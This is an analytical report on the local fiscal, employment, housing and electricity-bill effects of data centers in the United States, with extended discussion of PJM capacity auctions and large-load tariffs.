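- In Michigan, most districts have a guaranteed amount per student for operating costs. When local property tax for those costs goes up, state aid goes down by about the same amount, so a data center adds little to the operating budget. It can still help to repay a district's building debt.
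- Texas requires districts with a lot of taxable property per student to send some of their tax revenue to the state.
- Virginia's formula counts real estate but not business equipment. Loudoun's schools therefore lose some state aid because of the buildings and none because of the servers, which helps to explain why the county has done so well.

The state can spend the aid that a district loses in this way on other schools or services. But a developer who promises a school district several million dollars a year should say whether that is before or after the cut in aid. Schools also bear part of the cost of state sales tax exemptions. Policy Matters Ohio's *Why are Ohio kids paying for data centers?* (2026) estimates that Ohio's exemption cost traditional public schools about $374 million in 2025, assuming that the legislature would have given them their usual share of the revenue.

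### New public costs

Data centers need fewer public services than most development. They bring few workers, and therefore few new students, so they are usually better for a county's budget than housing of the same value. Bruce Palmer, a former commissioner in Habersham County, Georgia, made this argument for a proposed $300 million data center. The county is short of firefighters and could use the extra revenue to raise their pay.

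A large campus can still require new roads, water mains, sewers and fire equipment, often before the county receives the tax revenue. New Albany uses some of its charges to pay for infrastructure, and its agreements with developers limit water and sewer use. The Georgia study's $27.8 million and Abilene's $22.6 million are estimates of revenue before subtracting any of these costs, so the gain to the community will be smaller.

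### Promised and collected revenue

Very few studies have followed data centers over time to compare the tax revenue officials promised with what they collected. Even the Georgia study, which the state ordered, does not make this comparison. Confidential agreements make it difficult, and most large AI campuses are too new for a fair test. Reporters have made partial comparisons, usually of projects still under construction.

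Edged Atlanta stands on an old rail yard that used to generate no property tax. Fulton County's development authority expects the project to generate $65 million over ten years. With one of three buildings finished, the county assesses the site at about $21 million. Even if all of that were taxable at the Georgia study's average rate, it would bring in less than $800,000 a year, compared with the forecast's average of $6.5 million a year. The remaining buildings and their servers would have to supply nearly all of the difference.

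In Fayette County, south of Atlanta, a multibillion-dollar QTS campus now pays $1.2 million a year in property tax, up from $36,000 in 2021. The head of the local development authority expects the community to start seeing the benefits in 2027 or 2028. Both projects could still meet their forecasts, but they show that heavy construction traffic can arrive years before most of the tax revenue.

Not every forecast looks inflated. Marietta, Georgia, expects more than $5 million in tax revenue in the first operating year from a $630 million data center with no local tax break. A project of that value would owe about $9 million at the average rate in the Georgia study, so the city could collect less than that and still meet its forecast.

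The mayor of Covington, east of Atlanta, says an Amazon campus could bring in enough revenue for the city to stop charging homeowners property tax, if the city council and state legislature agree. That might work while the servers are new and their taxable value is high. To keep homeowners exempt as the servers age, the city would need Amazon to keep buying equipment, or enough savings to last until the next replacement.

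## How many jobs do data centers create, and who gets them?

Most of a data center's taxable value is in equipment, which needs few people to run it. In fiscal year 2024, operators in Virginia reported 1,197 net new jobs and about $32 billion of investment, or roughly $27 million per job. The next year they reported 1,610 jobs and $48.6 billion, about $30 million per job, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation. These ratios exaggerate the cost of adding a job, because some of the money only replaced old servers. Even so, a town that mainly wants permanent jobs gets very few for the money invested.

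Announcements often run together four kinds of job:

| Kind of job | Typical number | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | About 1,500 at the peak for one building | 12 to 18 months per building |
| Permanent staff | 50 to 200 at a hyperscale campus | As long as the site runs |
| Contractors on site | Varies, and companies often don't report it separately | As long as the contract |
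| Jobs inferred from spending | Two to four for each direct job, depending on the model | As long as the spending continues |

The range for permanent staff comes from *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026). Some campuses employ more. Meta's $2.5 billion campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, had over 1,300 construction workers at its peak and supports over 300 operations jobs, according to an article in the trade magazine *Site Selection* with the same title as the paper.

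Guards, cleaners and cooling technicians may work at a data center every day but be employed by a contractor, so it is often unclear whether job counts include them. This may explain the conflicting counts for Meta's data center in Gallatin, Tennessee. A job target means little unless the contract says whether it includes these workers.

Construction and permanent jobs are easier to compare in job-years (one person working for one year). A building site that averages 1,000 workers for 15 months provides 1,250 job-years, which a permanent staff of 50 would take 25 years to match. Construction may therefore provide most of the employment, which critics overlook if they dismiss the work as temporary.

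### How a model turns spending into jobs

The largest job totals usually come from an input-output model. The analyst starts with direct jobs, then adds indirect jobs at suppliers and induced jobs at the shops and clinics where all these workers spend their wages.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a data center. The analyst assumes that 20 percent of the money goes to local firms and that each $1 million of local spending pays for five direct jobs for a year. Each direct job supports another 0.3 indirect jobs and 0.4 induced jobs, so the multiplier is 1.7:

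1,000 × 0.20 × 5 × 1.7 = 1,700 job-years

The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Share spent locally | Workers who would otherwise be idle | Job-years added |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | All | 3,400 |
| 20% | All | 1,700 |
| 20% | Half | 850 |
| 10% | Half | 425 |

The local share of spending has a large effect on job estimates because servers are the biggest expense and few places make them. An analyst who treats servers as a local purchase will count thousands of jobs as local when they are in other states or countries.

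The standard model also assumes that every worker would otherwise be idle. If an electrician leaves a hospital project for a data center, the model counts a new job, even if the hospital project is delayed. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid note that models that account for this displacement typically produce smaller totals. The assumption is more reasonable when other building work is scarce. Real Estate News' *Will data centers impact housing* (2026) reports that an economist for the builders attributed all of construction's growth in July 2026 to data centers, which suggests that some workers might not have found other jobs.

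Most of the jobs in Virginia's official totals for data centers are estimates from a model. Operators reported 9,395 employees in fiscal 2025, and the state's economic development agency estimated that they supported another 22,107 jobs, about 2.4 for each employee. To estimate the data centers' total spending, the agency multiplied their payroll by 66.67, on the assumption that payroll is 15 percent of spending. But a 15 percent share requires a multiplier of 6.67, and 66.67 would fit a share of 1.5 percent, so one of the published numbers must be wrong. If payroll is 15 percent of spending and the agency really multiplied by 66.67, it probably overestimated the jobs at suppliers by a lot.

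A sound model can still mislead if officials credit a tax break with every job it produces, as Georgia's auditors did at first.

### The industry's estimate for Washington State

The accounting firm PwC estimated that data centers provided nearly 9,000 jobs in Washington in 2023, plus 39,000 indirect jobs, according to GeekWire (2026). The Data Center Coalition commissioned the work.

PwC's figure for direct jobs looks high if it covers only people who work inside data centers. Virginia's operators reported only 7,955 employees in fiscal 2024, yet a national atlas used by Bahar and Wright lists 292 data centers in Virginia and at most 92 in Washington. Virginia's employee count leaves out operators that don't use the state's tax exemption, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. PwC may have counted a broader industry, including people in technology companies' offices.

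The estimate of indirect jobs is also high, at more than four for each direct job. At Virginia's ratio, which may itself be too high, 9,000 direct jobs would support about 21,000 indirect jobs rather than 39,000.

Washington State's two reviews of its tax exemption counted fewer than 200 jobs between them, far below PwC's figure of 48,000. The reviews left out many workers, so they don't prove PwC wrong, but the gap is large enough that legislators should ask how many of the 48,000 jobs are at data centers themselves.

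### Comparing counties with and without data centers

Economists can avoid using multipliers by measuring how employment changed across a whole county. But developers tend to choose places that are already growing, so a simple comparison counts growth that would have happened anyway as an effect of data centers.

Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, compare counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. That comparison can still mislead if a county attracted a data center because its prospects were improving.

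Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) tried to solve that problem in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* with a shift-share design. When worldwide demand for data centers rises, counties near long-distance fibre-optic lines should attract more of them, whatever is happening in the local economy. The researchers predicted each county's data center growth from two measures. One combined the county's distance from those lines with the growth of data centers in China. The other combined its 1980 share of the national urban college population with data center growth in the rest of the world. They used this predicted growth, instead of the actual growth, to estimate effects from 1995 to 2020.

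In May 2026, Bahar and Wright compared 93 counties that got their first large data center after 2008 with weighted averages of other counties whose employment had followed the same path. Their revised analysis, in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, expanded the sample to about 1,500 data centers and compared places that got one with places where a developer had announced a project and then canceled it.

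| Study | Employment | Wages | House prices in the county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and Zeng | +0.9% in three years, about +3.5% later | +1.1%, then about +5% | No estimate |
| Alvarez and colleagues | +3.9% | +5.9% in total wages | About +8% |
| Bahar and Wright, May 2026 | +4% to +5% | +3% | No clear effect |
| Brookings, revised results | 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county | No change | +2% to +5% |

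The percentages from Alvarez and colleagues apply to a roughly 2.7-fold rise in data center revenue (one unit on a logarithmic scale) in a county that already has data centers, not to the addition of one building.

Their employment estimate is also fragile. When the researchers compared counties only with others in the same state, it fell from 3.9 to 2.6 percent, which was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The college measure is a likely weakness, because cities with many educated people grew after 1995 for many other reasons. Another of their estimates implies that having any data center raised a county's employment by almost a fifth over the period, which is hard to believe when the buildings employ so few people. In a later revision, Alvarez and colleagues replaced the college measure with one based on where terrain made fiber routes cheap to build. They again found gains in employment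 and pay, and the new measure did not systematically predict how counties were doing before the data center boom.

Bahar and Wright's results changed the most. Their May estimate implied about 4,400 additional jobs in the median county six years after the first data center opened. The revised figure is 100 to 200 jobs, but it seems to cover mainly data processing and telecommunications, while the 4,400 covered all private employment. The closest match in the May draft is about 500 jobs in the information sector, so the estimate still fell by more than half. The revised summary gives no figure for all private jobs.

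Many of those 100 to 200 people probably work at the data center itself. In a follow-up note, *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), Bahar and Wright attribute the growth in data processing jobs to the operator's staff. They also find wider gains in telecommunications around hyperscale sites, which need fibre contractors and network engineers, but not around colocation sites.

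Canceled projects are a good comparison because developers had judged those places suitable too, but there were only 52 such projects. The comparison also makes data centers look too good if developers pulled out because the local economy was weakening, or too bad if they pulled out because prosperous suburbs fought them.

The evidence on pay is weaker than it looks in the table. Alvarez and colleagues found that total wages and the number of tax returns both rose by 5.9 percent, so wages per return barely changed. Bahar and Wright's 3 percent wage gain disappeared in the revised results, which leaves Yue and Zeng's estimate as the main evidence for higher pay.

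According to Bahar and Wright, the economist Michael Hicks's study of Texas in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* found no measurable effect on total employment. That fits best with the small revised estimate, since an extra 200 jobs would be hard to detect in a large county. It is also compatible with Yue and Zeng's finding of negligible gains in jobs and wages in less populous counties. In metropolitan counties, they found that employment rose by 4.1 percent and wages by 5.5 percent. Small-county officials who quote the national average of 3.5 percent to residents are probably promising too much.

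These studies mostly cover data centers built before the AI boom. A gigawatt campus could bring more construction work than any project in the studies, though its permanent staff may not grow in proportion.

### House prices near the site

Studies of whole counties tend to find that house prices rise, while studies of the nearest streets often find that they fall. Both findings can be right, because more workers and higher incomes raise demand across a county, but noise and transmission lines mainly affect the people nearby.

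*Data Centers Lower Nearby Housing Values* (Schlauch and Greenhill, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of a local fall in home prices. It compares home sales near newly announced large data centers with sales in similar areas where developers announced data centers later. Over the five years after an announcement, prices averaged 3 percent lower within three miles than in the comparison areas, and 7.2 percent lower within one mile, or $28,800 on a $400,000 house.

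Before 2021, property prices near a data center fell mainly when it began operating. For more recent projects, prices fell almost entirely when the project was announced, so neighbours can lose money years before the town collects much tax. Schlauch and Greenhill estimate the total loss nationwide at $20.6 billion.

Other studies disagree about the size and reach of the effect:

- Liu (2026), in *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents*, a Princeton student thesis on Virginia and Texas, compared homes within 1.5 miles with homes 5 to 10 miles away. The average effect was close to zero, but prices near medium-sized and large data centers were 1.3 to 1.8 percent lower.
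- A national study described in The Close's *New Research Offers Mixed Findings on Data Centers and Home Values* (2026) found that hyperscale openings lowered nearby prices by 6.8 percent, and that the effect faded only beyond about nine miles. Other large data centers had little effect.
- A June 2026 working paper found slower growth in house prices in affected communities, according to The Close. This is probably *When data centers arrive*, by Mingming Ao and colleagues, which Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, cites.

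George Mason University's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) found the opposite pattern in northern Virginia, where homes closer to data centers sold for more. But data centers there are near good roads, jobs and an airport, which buyers also want, so the pattern doesn't show what the same homes would have sold for without the data centers. The National Association of REALTORS' *Is there a data center effect on real estate* (2026) found no sign of weaker housing markets in counties with many data centers, but a county average can miss a drop in home prices within a mile of a data center.

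Higher prices elsewhere in the county are not good news for everyone either. Owners gain, while renters and first-time buyers pay more.

### Residents or travelling crews?

Public records rarely show where data center workers live. The job targets in tax-break laws usually specify how many jobs a company must create and the lowest wage it can pay, so a company can meet them by hiring people who commute from another county or move in from another state.

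A small county can't supply most of the workers needed to build a data center. About 5 percent of American jobs are in construction, so a county with 10,000 workers might have 500 construction workers. Building one data center takes about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction, many of them specialised electricians and pipefitters. Even if every local construction worker joined the project, two-thirds of the crew would have to come from elsewhere. Those workers spend money locally on motels and meals, but they send much of their pay home and compete with residents for rental housing.

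Yue and Zeng attribute the larger gains in metropolitan areas to the contractors, equipment suppliers and skilled workers already there. Some of the work also spreads across county lines. In their May draft, Bahar and Wright found small gains in neighbouring counties, so host counties did not seem to be taking jobs from them.

Communities can ask for a first-source agreement, which requires employers to consider local applicants before others, or for a contract that reserves a share of working hours for residents or apprentices. These terms are hard to enforce if they only require "best efforts," and reserving 50 percent of hours for residents is unrealistic where few of them have the skills. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled that a city's hiring preference for its own residents on public construction could violate the constitutional rights of people from other states. A private developer's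 voluntary promise to hire locally carries less legal risk.

Training can help residents get the permanent jobs, which last long enough to be worth training for. In 2024 Microsoft announced a program with Gateway Technical College, near its campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, to train more than 1,000 people over five years for data center and other technology jobs. That is far more than the campus employs, so many graduates will probably need to work elsewhere.

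Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity* argues that developers and communities have treated data centers like warehouses, accepting a burst of construction followed by tax revenue but few other ties to the local economy. But the American Planning Association suggests that low staffing could suit communities that are losing working-age people, since they might struggle to find enough workers for a factory.

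### The building trades' case for a series of projects

Construction unions have a good answer to the complaint that their members' jobs are temporary. All construction jobs end, so electricians care more about whether another project starts nearby. Unions have used this argument to defend data centers in several states, and in Washington they were among the groups that testified against a bill to regulate the industry's energy and water use, GeekWire reported.

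If developers in a region start one building every year, and each needs an average of 1,000 workers for 15 months, the region has steady work for about 1,250 people. That work can also last long enough for a local apprentice to qualify, which usually takes four or five years in the electrical trade. But if developers start no more buildings, nearly all of the work ends within 15 months.

Some evidence suggests that construction work continues after the first data center opens. Bahar and Wright's May draft found construction employment 11 percent higher, or about 700 jobs in the median county, six years after the first opening. About half of the counties had attracted more data centers by then. Yue and Zeng also found larger total gains in counties that attracted several data centers within five years. Alvarez and colleagues, however, found large effects on construction employment up to 2005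 and 2010 but much smaller ones up to 2015 and 2020, and the 2020 effect almost vanished when they compared counties within the same state.

The argument also applies better to the workers than to any one town. A union's territory often covers several counties, so its members can drive to the next site. A town that hosts a single building gets the construction work only once, though the same crew may go on to build another thirty miles away.

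## Do data centers raise their neighbours' electricity bills?

The best national evidence suggests that data centers did not raise household electricity rates before 2025 and may have lowered them slightly. Since then, they have added billions of dollars to the cost of power in the mid-Atlantic. Both findings can be right because a very large new customer pushes other customers' rates both up and down.

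Much of a utility's spending is fixed. Its power lines, substations and plants cost about the same however much customers use them, so a data center that helps pay for them leaves less for everyone else to pay. But a data center may need new plants and lines, or push up the price of power that is already scarce. State regulators generally let a utility charge its customers for all reasonable costs plus a profit, so other customers usually pay whatever the data center doesn't.

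### How one data center changes everyone else's rate

Suppose a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year. It has $800 million in fixed costs and spends 4 cents per kilowatt-hour on fuel and other running costs, so its customers pay an average of 12 cents. A new data center draws about 285 megawatts around the clock, or 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Large customers usually pay less than households, partly because they don't use the small local wires.

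The data center pays $200 million a year, half for the running costs of supplying its electricity and half toward the utility's fixed costs.

| Situation | Cost left for other customers | Their average rate |
|---|---|---|
| No data center | $1.2 billion | 12 cents |
| Data center uses spare capacity | $1.1 billion | 11 cents |
| It needs new equipment costing $150 million a year, and pays only the 8 cents | $1.25 billion | 12.5 cents |
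| It needs the same equipment and pays for it separately | $1.1 billion | 11 cents |
| It pays for the equipment, but scarcity adds $200 million to what others pay for power | $1.3 billion | 13 cents |

For a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, each one-cent change in the price per kilowatt-hour changes the monthly bill by $9. Whether the household gains or loses from the new equipment depends on who pays for it. But in the last row, the neighbours' bills rise even though the data center pays every cost on its own contract, because the utility buys power in a regional market where prices have risen.

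### The national evidence up to 2024

Developers look for cheap electricity, so comparing rates in states with many and few data centers does not show whether data centers raise bills. To address this, *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) uses an instrumental variable, something that affects where data centers go but should not affect electricity prices in any other way. The variable is the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan laid out in each state. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow those highways, and data centers need fibre. Highways also attract people and business, so the paper adjusts for each state's population and economic output.

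The study combined federal data on household electricity sales and revenue with S&P Global's records of data centers that opened or expanded between 2015 and 2024. The sample covers 48 states and 21.3 gigawatts of new data center capacity, and excludes cryptocurrency mining. The model holds household electricity use fixed, so a change in what households paid is a change in their average rate.

| Method | Change in household rates for 10% more data center capacity |
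|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, comparing each state with itself over time | −0.03% |
| Highway instrument, 2015–2024 | −0.4% |
| Highway instrument, 2019–2024 | −0.2% |
| Highway instrument, year-to-year changes | 0 |

The second row is the researchers' preferred result, but it is less reliable than it looks because the highway plan only weakly predicts where data centers went in those years. The first-stage F statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is 7.8, below the customary minimum of 10. A test designed for weak instruments still rules out a price increase, but the largest plausible decrease is almost nine times the smallest. The instrument is stronger for 2019 to 2024 (F = 21.6), and the estimated effect is half as large.

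The highway plan also never changes, so this method can't compare a state with its own past and instead compares states within 16 regions. California, Florida, New York and Texas are each their own region, so the comparison provides no evidence about them, even though Texas is one of the biggest data center markets in the country. Highway mileage may also be correlated with other things that affect rates, such as a state's size or how much open land it has for wind farms.

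The researchers give the example of an average household in a state where data center capacity grew by 160 percent from 2019 to 2024, and say this growth lowered the household's rates by 6 percent. Both numbers need correcting. The 160 percent comes from a difference of 1.6 on a logarithmic scale, which means capacity grew about fivefold. The 6 percent uses the estimate for the whole decade, but their estimate for 2019 to 2024 implies a fall of a little under 3 percent.

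Watten and Blanford work for EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities, which earn more when they build for new customers. This funding is a reason to check the work carefully, which is easy to do because the paper reports the unfavourable tests alongside the favourable ones. Together, the tests are good evidence against a large national price increase before 2025 and weak evidence for a decrease.

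Ryan Wiser of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, that states where electricity demand grew tended to have below-average price increases. The steepest increases were in the Northeast and on the West Coast. In California, rates rose nearly 40 percent between 2021 and 2024, mainly because of wildfire costs. Watten and colleagues point out that Wiser's comparison can't establish cause, because growing companies may avoid expensive states.

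The paper also looked for signs that households were subsidising business customers in general. Within a state, a 10 percent increase in electricity sold to businesses was associated with about 1 percent less revenue from households. That counts against a widespread subsidy, but a national average can easily hide one utility with a bad contract.

Not all the research agrees. Ma cites 2026 studies of data centers' effects on local economies that found rising electricity prices.

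### What data centers have added to costs in the mid-Atlantic

PJM Interconnection runs the power grid for 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and the District of Columbia. Its territory includes northern Virginia. PJM pays power plants for the electricity they produce and for being available when demand is highest. It sets the second payment, called the capacity payment, in auctions that it normally holds three years ahead, based on a forecast of peak demand.

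The price rose more than ninefold in one auction and has stayed high. The table combines prices from *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026), a New Jersey state report, with estimates by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. The monitor compares what each auction cost with what it would have cost without data centers in the forecast.

| Year of delivery, from June | Price per megawatt-day | Data center demand in the forecast | Cost due to data centers | Remaining cost |
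|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | | | |
| 2025 | $269.92 | 7,927 MW | $9.3 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 | 11,993 MW | $7.3 billion | $8.9 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | 17,071 MW | $6.5 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 | 21,470 MW | $6.3 billion | $10.1 billion |

Over the four auctions, data centers added $29.4 billion, or 46 percent of the total, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026).

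The cost due to data centers fell by a third even though their forecast demand almost tripled, probably because PJM agreed a price cap with the region's governors. The cap has applied since the auction for 2026. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that that auction would have cost another $3.2 billion without it. Once the price reaches the cap, more data centers cannot push it higher, but the cost of a hypothetical auction without them can still rise, which narrows the gap between the actual and hypothetical costs.

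The last column also shows that capacity would have become much more expensive even without data centers. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission blames rising prices on new demand, the closure of old power plants and the slow arrival of new ones. Some critics put more of the blame on PJM itself. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a newsletter from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that errors in PJM's model of the grid will have cost its customers $12 billion from 2025 to 2027. SemiAnalysis sells data on the AI industry, so its readers may welcome that conclusion. The estimate doesn't really contradict the monitor, because a badly designed auction would make each new data center more expensive for everyone else.

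The monitor's estimate also has a weakness, because it appears to assume that the supply of power would have been the same without the data centers. Some owners might have closed old plants sooner, and prices would then have fallen by less than estimated.

The auction total doesn't show what households pay, because utilities with their own plants or long-term contracts aren't exposed to the auction price (PJM, 2026). A better guide is the average wholesale cost of power, which was $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026. Without data centers' effect on capacity, it would have been $103.40, according to Monitoring Analytics. The difference is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $10 a month for a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month and whose supplier passes on the full amount.

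That accounts for at most 29 percent of the increase in wholesale costs since the first half of 2025. Most of the increase came from the price of electricity itself, which was extremely high in January 2026. Data centers probably raised that price too, since they use a lot of electricity, but the monitor's figure includes only capacity costs. Utility Dive (2026) reports that the figure also excludes their effect on transmission costs.

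### Why past averages and present increases can both be true

The simplest explanation is timing, since the national study's data end in 2024 and PJM's capacity price jumped in June 2025. From January to May 2025, capacity averaged 5.4 percent of PJM's monthly wholesale costs, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). From June onward, capacity cost more than transmission for the first time since 2019. Wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54 percent from the year before, Utility Dive (2026) reported.

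Watten and colleagues work out when a new customer should lower average electricity rates. If the grid has spare capacity, the average retail price only has to exceed the running cost of producing the extra electricity. If it doesn't, the price also has to cover the cost of new plants. In their example, wholesale power costs about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour and a new gas plant adds less than 4 cents, even after a recent 60 percent rise in the cost of building one. The total is under 8 cents, well below an average retail price of 12 cents.

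Those wholesale and retail prices are from 2014 to 2016. In the first half of 2026, energy alone cost 7.3 cents in PJM, which would bring the total to about 11 cents. A data center that pays a typical large customer's rate could easily pay less than that. To judge the effect on households, the total should be compared with the data center's own rate rather than the average retail price, which includes the cost of neighbourhood wires that a data center doesn't use.

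The researchers warn that supply problems could reverse their result, citing backlogs for gas turbines, transformer shortages, tariffs on solar panels and stalled federal approvals for wind and solar projects. They also thought data centers had little effect on natural gas prices, because gas exports tie American prices to a much larger world market. But they add in a footnote that the 2026 blockade of the Strait of Hormuz left American exporters without enough capacity, which weakens that link.

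In its auction for 2027, PJM bought 6,517 megawatts less than it needed to meet its reliability standard. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the shortfall to the surge in data center demand and problems in global supply chains. The New Jersey report found that uncertainty about both data center demand and PJM's rules puts off investors, even though high prices are supposed to attract new power plants. Ma, who studied counties from 2010 to 2024, found that new generating capacity followed data centers in the West but not in the Northeast. Where it did follow, it seemed to take about three years, though that estimate is imprecise.

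A comparison between states can also miss a cost that they share. If data centers in Virginia raise the capacity price as much in Maryland and New Jersey as at home, Virginia will not look worse than its neighbours. Data centers use over 20 percent of Virginia's electricity, yet the state's rates rose by about the national average up to 2024. Watten and colleagues tested for effects on neighbouring states, but the highway instrument was far too weak to measure them reliably (F = 0.6).

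PJM's capacity market is regional, so a town's residents will pay more for capacity wherever in PJM a data center is built. Turning it away lowers their capacity costs only if it is built outside the region or not at all, which makes the argument about bills weaker than it sounds at a hearing. Local lines and substations are different, because one utility's customers may pay for those.

### Virginia's forecast and the cost of new lines

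A 2024 review by JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit commission, found that data centers had so far paid electricity rates that fairly covered the costs they caused. But it projected that by 2040 a typical household served by Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, could pay $14 to $37 more a month for generation and transmission, after adjusting for inflation. The increase would come from building a lot of new infrastructure quickly and sharing the cost among all customers.

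Utilities can also shift costs onto households through individual contracts. Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative reviewed nearly 50 regulatory cases for *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025). They describe special contracts in which a utility offers a data center a discount and asks the state regulator to approve the terms in a confidential proceeding. Outsiders can't see the price, so they can't check whether it covers the cost of service. If it doesn't, the utility can try to recover the rest from other customers in its next general rate case.

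They also describe how a utility may build a transmission line mainly for one data center, while federal rules let it spread the cost across a wide area. State rules then divide the utility's share among types of customer, using formulas that regulators wrote before anyone expected such large loads. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated that in 2024 customers in seven PJM states took on $4.3 billion of costs for connecting data centers to the transmission system. Data centers pay transmission charges too, so households did not bear the full $4.3 billion.

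Martin and Peskoe show how costs can move from data centers to households, but not how much has moved in total, partly because of secrecy. In Michigan, the state regulator approved DTE's contracts for the Saline Township project in December 2025 without a contested hearing, and DTE had blacked out much of the public version.

### Large-load tariffs

A large-load tariff puts data centers under their own electricity rates and contract terms, so a utility need not negotiate each protection from scratch. Most of the new tariffs require a long contract and a minimum payment, which the customer owes even if it uses little or no electricity. Some also require financial security and a fee for leaving early. Watten and colleagues list Kansas, Michigan and Delaware among the states that have pursued such commitments.

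Ohio was one of the first states to adopt such a tariff. Since 2025, new data centers above 25 megawatts in AEP Ohio's territory have had to pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they say they will need, for up to 12 years. After regulators approved the rule, requests for service fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000. Many of the dropped requests were probably speculative, so the tariff helped other customers before it collected any money, because the utility no longer had to plan for data centers that nobody seriously intended to build.

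Virginia regulators created a new rate class for Dominion's largest customers that starts in 2027. These customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted demand for transmission and distribution, but only 60 percent for generation. The generation minimum may matter more, because power plants cost far more than local lines. In the earlier example, if the company abandoned the project but kept paying 85 percent of the $150 million yearly equipment cost, other customers would have to cover $22.5 million, or about $2 a month per household. At 60 percent, they would have to cover $60 million, or more than $5 a month per household.

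The length of the contract matters as much as the percentage, because customers can be paying for a substation or power plant for 30 or 40 years, long after a 14-year contract ends. There is also a risk that the company that owes the minimum payment can't pay it. Developers often sign through a shell company, so regulators need a parent company's guarantee or a deposit to secure the money in case of bankruptcy.

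A separate rate can also correct ordinary charges that were too low, which is the purpose of TVA's new rate for data centers. Virginia's new tax on data centers' electricity is different because the money goes to the state, not to the utility's other customers.

None of these tariffs can fully protect a household in PJM from higher capacity prices. They govern what a data center pays its own utility, while the auction sets one price that suppliers across the region pay. The Joint Consumer Advocates, who represent ratepayers in PJM states, have objected to plans that would charge utilities without data centers for costs that data centers cause elsewhere.

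### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, seven large technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers' need for energy and infrastructure.

Joseph Bowring, who leads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep that promise in PJM under its current rules. A company can pay for its own lines and even its own power plant, but its demand can still raise the price for everyone as long as it is in the forecast for the general auction. Bowring wants data centers to contract for new generation themselves. PJM would buy capacity for the rest in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts that the data centers would pay for.

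His proposal would do more to achieve the pledge's aim than the pledge itself does, but data centers would still compete with everyone else for turbines, transformers and construction workers. Buying the output of existing plants would not help households, because it would leave less electricity for the general auction.

PJM chose a different approach, a one-time "backstop" purchase of extra capacity that staff originally put at about 6,800 megawatts. *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026) reports that federal regulators approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay. PJM delayed the purchase in September. More than six months after the pledge, the region with the clearest evidence of rising costs still had no settled way to make data centers pay them. The pledge also doesn't cover developers that didn't sign it, unless their customers signed it and insist on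 the same terms.

### If the data center never arrives

If a utility builds a substation or power plant for a data center that is then cancelled, it will normally ask the regulator to let it recover the cost, known as a stranded cost, from its other customers. The regulator can refuse if the utility acted imprudently, but building for a customer with a signed contract will often look reasonable. In the example above, if the equipment costing $150 million a year is in place and the data center pays nothing, the other customers' average rate rises from 12 cents to 13.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which adds $13.50 to a household's monthly bill.

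Wisconsin customers already bear stranded costs, since they are still paying for closed coal plants. But an abandoned grid connection may be easier to reuse than an abandoned factory, because developers are short of sites with power. Unless the whole industry is cutting back, another company may take over the connection within a year or two, and its cost would be stranded only until then.

In PJM, customers are also paying for expected demand before it exists. Of the $6.5 billion that data centers added to the auction for 2027, about $6.2 billion came from data centers not yet built, Utility Dive reported in January 2026. If those projects are late or never open, customers will still have paid all the region's power plants a higher price, and a clawback or minimum payment in a local contract won't recover that money.

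By November 2026, utilities in PJM had cut their forecasts of large new loads so much that the backstop purchase might shrink from 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630, according to analysts cited in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). Local opposition may be part of the reason. In a letter to PJM, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, cited the "worsening climate for local approvals of data centers" alongside stricter vetting of demand forecasts.

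State consumer advocates and the market monitor have since asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it takes data centers out of the forecast. They warn that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*. But if PJM leaves out data centers that do open and nobody has bought capacity for them, the existing shortage will get worse. Whatever PJM decides, past auctions will affect household bills for years. Payments from the July 2026 auction don't begin until June 2028, as Egan (2026) explains in *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers*.

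### Water and sewer rates

Water rates work similarly, because the costs of pipes, pumps and treatment plants are also mostly fixed. A data center can lower other customers' rates if the water system has spare capacity, but it can raise them if it requires a new treatment plant and the developer doesn't pay for the plant. But there is no regional water auction, so a town's own contract can provide much more of the protection against higher rates.

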